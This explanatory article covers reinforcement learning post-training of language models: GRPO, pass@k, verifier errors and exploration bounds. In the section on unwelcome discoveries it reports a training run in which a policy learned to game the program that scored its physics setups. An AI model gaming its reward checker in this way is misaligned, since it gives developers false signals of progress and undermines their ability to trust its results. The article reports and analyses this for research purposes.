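# Hard exploration in the post-training of large language models: finding new behaviours without human annotation

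## How a language model is trained on rewards for its own answers

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first fit the probabilities to a very large body of human text (pretraining), then adjust them in further stages to make the model useful (post-training). In one kind of post-training, the model attempts problems, a program checks the attempts, and an optimiser makes the successful ones more probable. This has worked very well in mathematics and programming, but it can only strengthen an answer that the model has produced at least once, and on very difficult problems a model may produce thousands of answers without a single success. Researchers call the difficulty of getting that first success hard exploration, a term older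 than language models.

### One problem through the loop

Lambert's (2026) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. Suppose developers give a model this problem as a prompt and sample sixteen complete answers. Each answer, including its working, is called a rollout. The model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, is called the policy. The rollouts differ because the sampling is random. Several list the primes correctly and reach 77, but one counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, and another leaves out 2 and gets 75.

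A verifier then checks each rollout. Here it is a few lines of code that extract the number from a marked box at the end of the answer, compare it with 77, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it would be a set of tests that run the model's code. This is an outcome reward, since it depends only on the final result. The optimiser then changes the model's parameters to make the rewarded rollouts slightly more probable and the others slightly less, and the loop starts again with the changed model.

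Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, ran this loop at scale at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model (the model before this stage), without first training it to imitate worked solutions. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with sixteen rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, the share of single attempts that were correct rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

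### From imitation to reward

The older way to adapt a model is supervised fine-tuning. Someone supplies pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of $y$ in turn. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the objective, with $\pi_\theta$ here for a model with parameters $\theta$, it is to maximise

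$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. Fine-tuning can still change the model's behaviour a lot. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with more questions about capitals, because that is a likely continuation of such a text. After fine-tuning on questions with answers, the model replies that it is Paris. The drawback is that this training needs a source for every answer $y$.

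Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the supplied answer with a score. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward of an answer drawn from the model itself,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

which for a reward of 1 or 0 is simply the probability that one rollout passes the verifier. No one can compute the sum over all possible answers, but its gradient has a convenient form. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is again an average over answers drawn from the model:

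$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, we sample some answers, find for each one the change of parameters that would make it more probable, weight that change by the answer's reward, and average. The verifier can be any program, because the formula does not require the derivative of $r$. With rewards of 1 and 0, the update is very similar to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning does exactly that, by saving those answers and training the model on them as demonstrations.

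In this raw form the estimate is noisy. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline from the reward, so that a rollout counts for how much better or worse it did than expected. A baseline that does not depend on the particular rollout leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples is zero. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way of getting one, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Yang and colleagues count among the two methods that dominate current practice. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$, the weight that takes the place of $r$ in the formula above, is

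$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j .$$

If four of the sixteen rollouts on the primes problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a sound first step in an answer that later goes wrong is penalised as much as the mistake. If all sixteen rollouts fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

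The original version, which Guo and colleagues also used, divides $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That matters for rare successes. With four correct rollouts in sixteen the division turns 0.75 into about 1.7; with one correct in sixteen it turns 0.94 into about 3.9. Lambert describes the resulting trade-off: the division favours questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which some researchers regard as a bias and remove, but removing it gives less weight to exactly those problems where a single rollout found the answer. (Full GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy, and may add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.)

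### Counting attempts

One success in sixteen and one in ten thousand are very different situations, and researchers need a measure that separates them. The standard one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single rollout passes with probability $p$ and the rollouts are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

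*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard by using it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. The paper shows three problems that one sample from Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, the chance of solving the second at least once rises to about 84%. For the third, the chance is 39% with a hundred attempts and 99% with a thousand. Across the paper's 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample each, and repeated sampling solved 70.2% with a hundred samples each. Many of the problems that Codex seems unable to solve at $k=1$ are therefore ones it can solve, but with low probability on each attempt.

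In practice $p$ is unknown, and Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased result. Because the curve flattens as $p$ grows, the estimate comes out too low on average. Their remedy is to draw $n\ge k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ out of the $n$ includes a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

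For one success in 200 samples and $k=100$, this method gives 50%, where the naive formula gives 39%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the method assumes independent samples from the same model on the same prompt, and that its result is meaningless when an evaluator counts something else as an attempt, such as the separate test cases of one submission.

### How far to trust a verifier

An answer matcher compares only final answers, so it can reward a model that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and read samples of the reasoning by hand to guard against it, but one of the answers they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the right answer is 73. The model adds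 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. Later it adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. It then subtracts the second total from the first, so the errors cancel and the model still arrives at 73. An answer matcher gives this rollout a reward of 1, and training makes the errors more probable along with everything else in it.

Lean, a formal language for mathematics, removes that weakness because its software checks every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system, explains how Lean works. A user or a model states a theorem and then applies tactics. Each tactic is a small program that transforms the state of the proof, meaning the facts established so far and the goals that remain. One tactic in the paper's example, `let p := minFac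 (n! + 1)`, gives the name *p* to the smallest factor of *n*! + 1 greater than 1, which is the first step in a classic proof that there are infinitely many primes. Together the tactics produce a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. A part of Lean called the kernel checks that the term is valid, so it would reject a proof in which two errors cancel out.

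The kernel checks a proof only against the statement written in Lean, so it can't detect when a program has mistranslated the original problem into Lean. These errors harm training less than one might expect because, as Hubert and colleagues note, a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that a model can try to prove or disprove.

### What people still supply

This kind of training is often described as working without human annotation, which is accurate about one stage, the loop above. In that loop, nobody writes solutions for the model to copy or ranks its attempts. OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used both example answers and comparisons. People wrote most of the roughly 10,000 example answers, and then, by Lambert's account, another model learned from comparisons between answers to about 33,000 prompts.

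People are still involved in every other part of the process. They wrote the pretraining text and usually the problems, and for an answer matcher someone has to know that the answer is 77. Guo and colleagues think the key lies "in the provision of hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier" and enough computing power. AlphaProof used about a million problems written in ordinary mathematical language, and before its RL stage it learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human-written Lean proofs. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so for the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of more readable reasoning. It also used human annotation for tasks such as writing, where no reliable verifier exists.

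### Exploration, before and after pretraining

In supervised fine-tuning, the training data exist before training starts. In the RL loop, as *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) observes, the model generates all of them, including the wrong answers. Training must therefore balance exploitation, which repeats what has earned reward so far, against exploration, which tries something else that usually earns less but is occasionally better. For a language model, the simplest way to control this balance is the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred, since with many attempts variety is worth some loss of average quality.

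Researchers knew of tasks where a little randomness was not enough to find a good policy long before anyone applied RL to language models. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) classed an Atari video game as easy to explore if small random departures from the current policy were enough to find a high-scoring one, and as hard otherwise. A well-known hard game is Montezuma's Revenge, where the player gets no reward until it reaches a key. To get there, it has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. DQN, a leading game-playing algorithm of its day, still had a score of 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

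Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, explain why random exploration fails in the game. The chance of reaching the key is the chance of getting down the first ladder times the chance of crossing the rope, and so on, and the product is far smaller than any of its factors. Uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. In a simplified version of the problem, an agent walks along a cliff, one of its two moves at each step sends it over the edge, and the only reward is at the far end. A path of $N$ steps takes on the order of $2^N$ random moves before the first success, so a path of twenty steps takes about a million. Salimans and Chen recorded one human playthrough, started the agent just before the end, and moved the starting point back as it learned. The number of moves needed then grew quadratically with the length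 of the path instead of exponentially, and in Montezuma's Revenge the agent finished with 74,500 points against the demonstration's 71,500. But the method needed a human demonstration and a game that the experimenters could restart from any point.

Reinforcement learning can work on a language model because pretraining has already narrowed the search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are around $10^{470}$ different texts of a hundred tokens, so an untrained network would face a much harder problem than the cliff walk and would never find a correct solution by chance. The Atari agents began with random parameters, but a pretrained model already puts nearly all its probability on grammatical, relevant text, and much of that on plausible mathematics. It may well get the primes problem right on the first try. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) suggests that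 this prior knowledge, which is much greater than anything the older agents had, may be what makes efficient exploration possible.

The same prior also confines the search, and Yue and colleagues call it a double-edged sword. They argue that almost every rollout stays close to what the base model already finds likely. A rollout that strays far is usually nonsense, so it earns no reward, and the update makes straying even less likely. Training therefore keeps pulling the policy towards familiar kinds of successful answers. This argument describes a tendency and is not a proof. By step 5,000 the policy is no longer the base model, and an answer that was out of reach at the start may now be close to something the policy does often. Developers can also adjust how strongly training holds the policy near the base model. Guo and colleagues used only a very weak penalty for drifting from a reference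 model, and they replaced that reference with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps.

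## Why rare success gives almost no training signal

### When every rollout fails

GRPO learns only from differences inside a group, since a rollout's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the group's average. Leaving aside the limits on step size, a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt adds this to the gradient:

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

If all the rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every $A_i$ is then 0, so $\hat g=0$, even if one rollout is correct until its last line and the rest are nonsense. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not help, because that is also 0 and the advantage becomes 0/0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes.

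If training penalises drift from a reference model, a group in which every attempt fails can still change the model, because the penalty has its own gradient and no reward gradient opposes it. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) warn in *VeriGate* that this can make the model unlearn what it had gained on hard problems.

GRPO's baseline is not to blame for the missing signal. Without any baseline, each rollout's weight is its reward, which is again 0. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has no correct answer to save. A baseline from a separate model that predicts rewards would give failures a small negative weight, but pushing down a few wrong answers reveals very little about which of the countless others is right. Even unlimited sampling would not remove the difficulty. If a rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the exact policy gradient is

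$$\nabla_\theta J=p\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ is correct}\big],$$

so, other things equal, it is a thousand times weaker at $p=10^{-6}$ than at $p=10^{-3}$.

In practice, the trainer samples only a handful of rollouts per prompt, and the training signal depends on how often a group contains both a success and a failure. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this probability as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the group size. When $p$ is small, this is close to $Gp$. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and groups of 8, the probability is about 0.8%, so a batch of 128 such prompts would contain, on average, about one group that provides any training signal.

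| Success rate of one rollout | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Rollouts needed for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 693 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | about 693,000 |

If each rollout runs to 16,000 tokens, a model that solves a problem in one of every thousand rollouts needs to generate about 11 million tokens for a 50% chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem in one of every million, it needs about 11 billion.

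An all-fail group is weak evidence of how hard a problem is, though. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model may well solve a problem within 256 samples and still show no success in 8 training rollouts. If each sample succeeds with probability $p=0.01$, pass@256 is about 92%, and so is the chance that all 8 rollouts fail. Larger groups would catch more of these problems but require proportionately more compute.

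### How small chances multiply

A model can have a success rate of one in a million on a problem even if no single step is very hard. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, its success rate is $p=0.5^{20}\approx 9.5\times10^{-7}$, or about one in a million. At 70% per step, $p=0.7^{20}\approx 8\times10^{-4}$, which is more than 800 times as high. The same calculation applies to the cliff walk, with moves in place of reasoning steps.

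Success on long problems is rare because the reliabilities of the steps multiply, but this also makes the success rate sensitive to small improvements. With $N$ steps at reliability $q$ each, the probability of success is $p=q^N$, so raising $q$ by one percent of its value raises $p$ by about $N$ percent (22% for 20 steps). Many of those steps, such as factoring an expression or checking a boundary case, also occur in easier problems, where the model does earn rewards. Training on the easier problems can therefore improve the odds on a problem that has never produced a reward. Suppose a training set has a thousand problems of 20 steps each, and the model samples a group of 8 rollouts per problem. At 50% reliability per step, it would take about 130 passes through the set, on average, to get one group with a success. At 70%, about six groups would contain a success on every pass.

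The formula is only a rough guide, because real steps are not independent and a model that checks its work can recover from a wrong one. It also assumes that the difficulty is spread evenly. Suppose that 19 of the steps succeed 95% of the time and the last needs an idea that occurs to the model once in 10,000 attempts. Then $p$ is about 4 in 100,000, and perfecting the other 19 steps only raises it to 10 in 100,000. Practice on shared steps helps much more with a long problem than with one that depends on a single unfamiliar idea.

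### A lower bound for methods that learn by sampling

So far the trainer has simply waited for luck. A better algorithm might look for new answers deliberately, for instance by steering the model away from what it has already tried. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove a limit on what any such algorithm can achieve, in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*

In their setting, the trainer starts from a base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and wants high reward without straying too far from it. The quantity to maximise is

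$$J_\beta(\pi)=J(\pi)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution lies from another and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. Write $\pi^\star_\beta$ for the policy that maximises it. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which this best policy raises the probability of any answer:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\pi^\star_\beta)=\sup_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

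If the best policy gives a particular correct answer half the time and the base model gives it once in a million tries, the coefficient is at least 500,000. Informally, the coefficient is how many answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance, so a large coefficient means poor coverage.

The proof also needs a precise account of what an algorithm may do. Foster and colleagues consider policies of the form

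$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\beta^{-1}\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle\big),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describe an answer (its features) and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ adjustable weights. The algorithm does not know $\phi$ or $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in advance and has to learn about them through a sampling oracle. In one query to the strong form of the oracle, it submits a prompt and any weights $\theta$ it likes, and receives one answer drawn from $\pi_\theta$ together with that answer's features. The weak form draws only from the base model. $T_{\text{comp}}$ is the number of sampling queries and $T_{\text{data}}$ is the number of times the algorithm asks for the reward of an answer. The algorithm's task is to return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose $J_\beta$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

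Theorem 2.1 then runs as follows. Let $C^\star$ and $Y$ be numbers of at least 2. Take any algorithm that completes the task with $T_{\text{data}}(\varepsilon,\delta)$ reward queries and $T_{\text{comp}}(\varepsilon,\delta)$ strong sampling queries whenever four conditions hold: the weights $\theta$ range over the unit ball; feature vectors have length at most 1 and the rewards of two answers differ by at most 1; $C_{\text{cov}}(\pi^\star_\beta)\le C^\star$; and there are at most $Y$ possible answers. Such an algorithm must make at least $Y/8$ reward queries, unless its number of sampling queries satisfies

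$$T_{\text{comp}}(\varepsilon,\delta)\ \ge\ c\cdot\min\left\{C^\star,\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on none of these quantities. (The proof sets $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 1/4.) Asking for the reward of an eighth of all possible answers is out of the question for text, with its $10^{470}$ strings of a hundred tokens. That leaves the bound on sampling.

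Foster and colleagues prove this with an example that has one prompt and one good answer, $y^\star$, with a reward of 1. The base model gives $y^\star$ with a tiny probability $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$, the larger of $1/C^\star$ and $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$. Otherwise it gives a null answer with a reward of 0. It never gives any of the other answers, which also have a reward of 0. The features of $y^\star$ form a vector $\theta^\star$ that points in a random direction in $d$-dimensional space, and all other answers have features of zero. An algorithm given $\theta^\star$ could use it as its weights, which would multiply the odds of $y^\star$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. Without $\theta^\star$, an algorithm draws only null answers until it first samples $y^\star$, and their zero features and zero rewards provide no information about $\theta^\star$.

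The algorithm can get a non-null reply by chance in three ways. It can keep sampling from the base model, which takes about $1/\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ draws. It can guess weights, but in many dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to $\theta^\star$, and the chance that their inner product exceeds $\beta$ is at most about $e^{-\beta^2d/2}$. Or it can submit guesses to the verifier, each with a $1/(Y-1)$ chance of being the hidden answer. If the total number of queries is too small to make any of these successes likely, the algorithm behaves as if every reply were null, and its final policy is unrelated to $y^\star$.

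The middle term of the minimum, $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, comes from the penalty for distance. With rewards between 0 and 1, the coverage coefficient cannot exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, because a policy that raised an answer's probability further would lose more to the penalty than it gained in reward. With $\beta=0.05$ and $d=8{,}000$, both exponential terms are $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If the coverage coefficient $C^\star$ is below that, it sets the bound.

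Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose number of samples is polynomial in the coverage coefficient and the other quantities of the problem, so for this class of policies coverage largely determines how many samples exploration needs. SpannerSampling needs few reward queries even when coverage is poor, because it compares the features of many sampled answers and sends only the informative ones to the verifier. Deliberate exploration can therefore save calls to a slow proof checker, but on the hardest instances it still requires generating many answers.

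### What the bound leaves open

The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that some problems with poor coverage defeat every algorithm of this kind. In the problem it constructs, a wrong answer contains no clue to the right one, whereas wrong attempts at a mathematics problem often share half their steps with a correct solution. The policies are also much simpler than a real model, corresponding roughly to a network in which training adjusts only the last layer. Finally, the oracle returns no probabilities, but developers can read from their own model how likely it was to write each token. Foster and colleagues say that access to these probabilities might reveal more, but leave the question open.

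The bound does not apply when the algorithm gets information from outside the training loop. The hidden answer is hard to find only because the algorithm must learn everything from its own samples, and a textbook solution, or just its first few lines, removes that restriction. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses the opening of a human-written solution in this way.

Changing the set of tasks is another possible solution. The construction has only one prompt, so there is no easier problem to practise on and the argument about shared steps does not apply. Evidence on whether easier problems help in practice is mixed. On a controlled task that the base model never solved, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that several purpose-built methods still had zero success, while mixing in easier examples worked. Qu and colleagues, working with competition mathematics,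 found that adding easy problems hindered progress on hard ones. The choice of easier problems probably matters a great deal, and research on formal proof has gone furthest in making that choice.

Rewarding partial progress does the most to reduce the number of verifier calls needed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified model in which each prompt has one correct answer of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. When the base model does no better than chance, the number of verifier calls needed to learn from outcome rewards can grow like $k^N$. If the verifier can check the answer after every token, the number grows like $Nk$. For 20 steps with two options each, that is about a million calls compared with 40, before constant factors. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect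 in small experiments, where a sufficiently dense and accurate reward taught behaviours that the base model had almost no chance of producing. However, it is hard to find a verifier that can judge partial progress. Lean, for example, can confirm that a tactic is legal, but a legal tactic may not bring the proof closer to completion.

Foster and colleagues describe another way around this problem, which keeps the outcome reward but explores token by token, returning to partial answers and trying other continuations. The relevant coefficient is then the largest factor by which any single token's probability must increase. It can be as small as 2 when the coefficient for whole answers of $H$ tokens is $2^H$. Their guarantee requires the best policy to have a simple form at every token, which in effect means that the algorithm can estimate how promising a partial answer is from its features.

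### Three reasons for a reward of zero

All of this assumes that a reward of zero means the model did not find the answer. But the reward is also zero when the model runs out of tokens before finishing a good solution, or when the verifier rejects a correct answer. Neither is an exploration problem, so making the model more inventive would be the wrong remedy.

Every training run limits each rollout to a token budget, and an answer cut off at the limit has no final result to check. Qu and colleagues warn that a tight budget makes easy problems look hard. Training on such problems often goes well, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning without having to discover anything. They therefore let rollouts run to as many as 32,000 tokens before classing a problem as hard. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that penalising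 cut-off answers adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out of the update helps at short budgets but not at long ones.

Verifiers often reject correct answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 responses that a widely used mathematics checker had marked wrong, and had two language models re-examine them. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses correct. The researchers read 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one. Typically, the rejected answer was partly in words, lacked a space, or gave an interval where the answer key had an inequality. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that 14% of correct responses are rejected. This is compatible with the *TinyV* figure, which is a share of rejected responses. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the checker rejects 14% of those, it rejects about 11 right answers along with the 20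 wrong ones, so more than a third of its rejections are mistakes.

Wrongly rejecting a correct answer does the most damage where success is rare. If a group of eight rollouts has four correct ones, losing one hardly matters, but if it has only one, losing it leaves the whole group with no training signal. Early in one training run with groups of eight, the checker in Xu and colleagues' study accepted no rollout for 50% of prompts, while the language models accepted none for 35%. The model being trained had therefore already produced a right answer for about three in ten of the prompts where the checker found none. These errors may also be more common on difficult problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that works without an answer key, which rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

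More sampling will not help if the answer key is wrong, or if a faulty translation into Lean has produced a false statement. The practical course is to rerun the failures with a larger budget, check them again with a different verifier, and read some of them, then use exploration only on the problems that remain.

### How often it happens, and what filtering does

Qu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on DAPO-MATH-17K, a popular set of mathematics problems for RL. With 32 attempts per problem and a budget of 16,000 tokens, the model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

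That share is an upper estimate of the problems that need real exploration. Some failures must come from the token budget or the verifier, and 32 attempts are too few to rule out occasional success. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 52% chance of failing all 32 attempts. Qu and colleagues used a stricter test for their own experiments, keeping only problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts with 32,000 tokens each. A stronger model would fail fewer of these problems, but its developers would then want harder ones.

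Ordinary training only slowly reduces the share of prompts for which no rollout earns a reward. Agrawal and colleagues measured this share for two older Qwen models before and after one pass of GRPO through the data. On the DAPO problems, it fell from 82.9% to 78.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 79.2% to 77.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On MATH, an easier set, it fell from 45.6% to 39.9% and from 41.7% to 39.3%, respectively. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of all-fail problems and the model's relative performance. This correlation does not show that all-fail groups hold a model back, because a weaker model fails more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

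Many developers respond by discarding the groups with no signal. If the model fails every rollout for half of the prompts in a batch of 128, at most 64 prompts contribute to the update, and the computation spent on updating from the rest is wasted. *ReNCE* (2026) describes the usual method, dynamic filtering, which samples more prompts than the batch needs, keeps those with both successes and failures, and repeats until the batch is full.

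Filtering makes better use of the updates, but it adds no information about the problems it drops. In groups of eight, a prompt with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 still passes the filter only 0.8% of the time, and meanwhile the policy trains on problems it can already sometimes solve. In dynamic filtering, a dropped prompt can at least come back. If other training has by then raised the reliability of each of its 20 steps from 50% to 70%, the policy may have a real chance of solving it. Screening before training removes that possibility. Xu and colleagues, for example, drew part of their training set from problems that another model had solved in exactly one of four attempts, a rule that excludes every problem with four failures for the whole run.

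## A new behaviour or an old one made more frequent?

Suppose that during training the policy begins to solve a problem that the base model failed in all 128 attempts. Either it has learned something the base model could not do, or it now often does what the base model did once in every few hundred tries. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about which usually happens, partly because "could not" has no fixed meaning for a language model.

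### Discovery depends on the number of attempts

A language model uses a function called the softmax to convert its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, which are never exactly zero. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is never zero either. In this sense a base model can already produce every proof that fits into its output, and no training could add to what it can do. Yue and colleagues accept this point but set it aside as impractical, because even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of samples.

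A useful definition therefore has to name a budget. Let $p_0$ be the chance that one rollout of the base model shows some behaviour, such as solving a given problem, and $p_1$ the same chance after training. The behaviour is a discovery at budget $k$ if the base model would probably not show it in $k$ samples and the trained model probably would:

$$1-(1-p_0)^k<\tfrac12<1-(1-p_1)^k .$$

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a billion samples and the trained model solves it three times in ten. With a budget of 1,000 samples, the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving it, and the trained model is practically certain to. The problem counts as a discovery at every budget from 2 samples to about 693 million, where the base model's chance reaches one half. At 16,000 tokens per sample, 693 million samples would take about 11 trillion tokens. The base model "could already solve"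 the problem, as the objection says, but this has no practical consequences.

Training has raised the probability by a factor of 300 million here. With a coverage coefficient that large, waiting for a first success would be impractical, so training must have reached the solution in stages or with outside help. If the solution has 20 independent steps, raising the reliability of each from 35% to 94% is enough to produce this increase. In that case, the base model already took each step about a third of the time, and only the complete solution is new. The same two success rates could also describe a solution with 19 routine steps and one idea that the base model almost never produces. Success rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, and much of the argument about "new" reasoning is about whether to count steps or whole solutions.

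$p_0$ is also hard to estimate, because even 256 failures in a row can be bad luck. If a benchmark has many problems with a 1% success rate, some will look impossible before training and solvable afterwards even if nothing has changed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) handles this by sorting problems by estimated success rate. A problem is out of reach if the base model's pass@256 is 40% or less, which corresponds to about one success in 500 samples. It is on the boundary if pass@256 is above 40% but the base model still succeeds on less than 10% of samples.

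The sampling settings also affect which answers a model can produce. Most of the experiments below sample each token only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. An answer that needs a token outside that group can't be sampled, even if the softmax gives it a nonzero probability.

### New to the model, new to humanity

A behaviour can be new to the base model but already well known to people. Nearly all the evidence in this debate concerns such behaviours, because the experiments use problems with known answers. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026 was new to people, since no mathematician had proved the conjecture before. But we cannot tell from the proof how the model found it. Pretraining, RL and the amount of search at inference could each have made the difference, and separating their effects would require giving earlier versions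 of the model the same problem and the same amount of search.

A discovery can also be unwelcome. If a verifier has a fault, an answer that exploits it earns the same reward as a correct one, and a policy that explores well will find such an answer sooner. By the definition above, an exploit that the base model would rarely have found is as much a discovery as a new proof. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) describes a small case in which one version of a training run on physics problems rewarded the policy for setting up each problem correctly, and the policy learned to game the program that scored the setups. Yang could not measure whether that version had any useful effect.

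### The base model at large k

Yue and colleagues compared RL-trained models with their base models over many attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained with GRPO and released. They took up to 1,024 samples per problem on the hardest sets. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. Results on programming and visual problems were similar.

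They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two models also solve mostly the same problems. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

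The base model's lead would mean little if it were only guessing final answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its successes on the hardest problems of GSM8K, an easy set of word problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one sample had sound reasoning. The same was true of five of six problems from a filtered set of AIME problems, though their printed example contains two errors that cancel out, which suggests they read somewhat generously. They also raised the RL model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, but it still fell short at large $k$. To check that their method could detect an expansion in what a model can solve, they tested a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. Its curve stayed above the base model's throughout.

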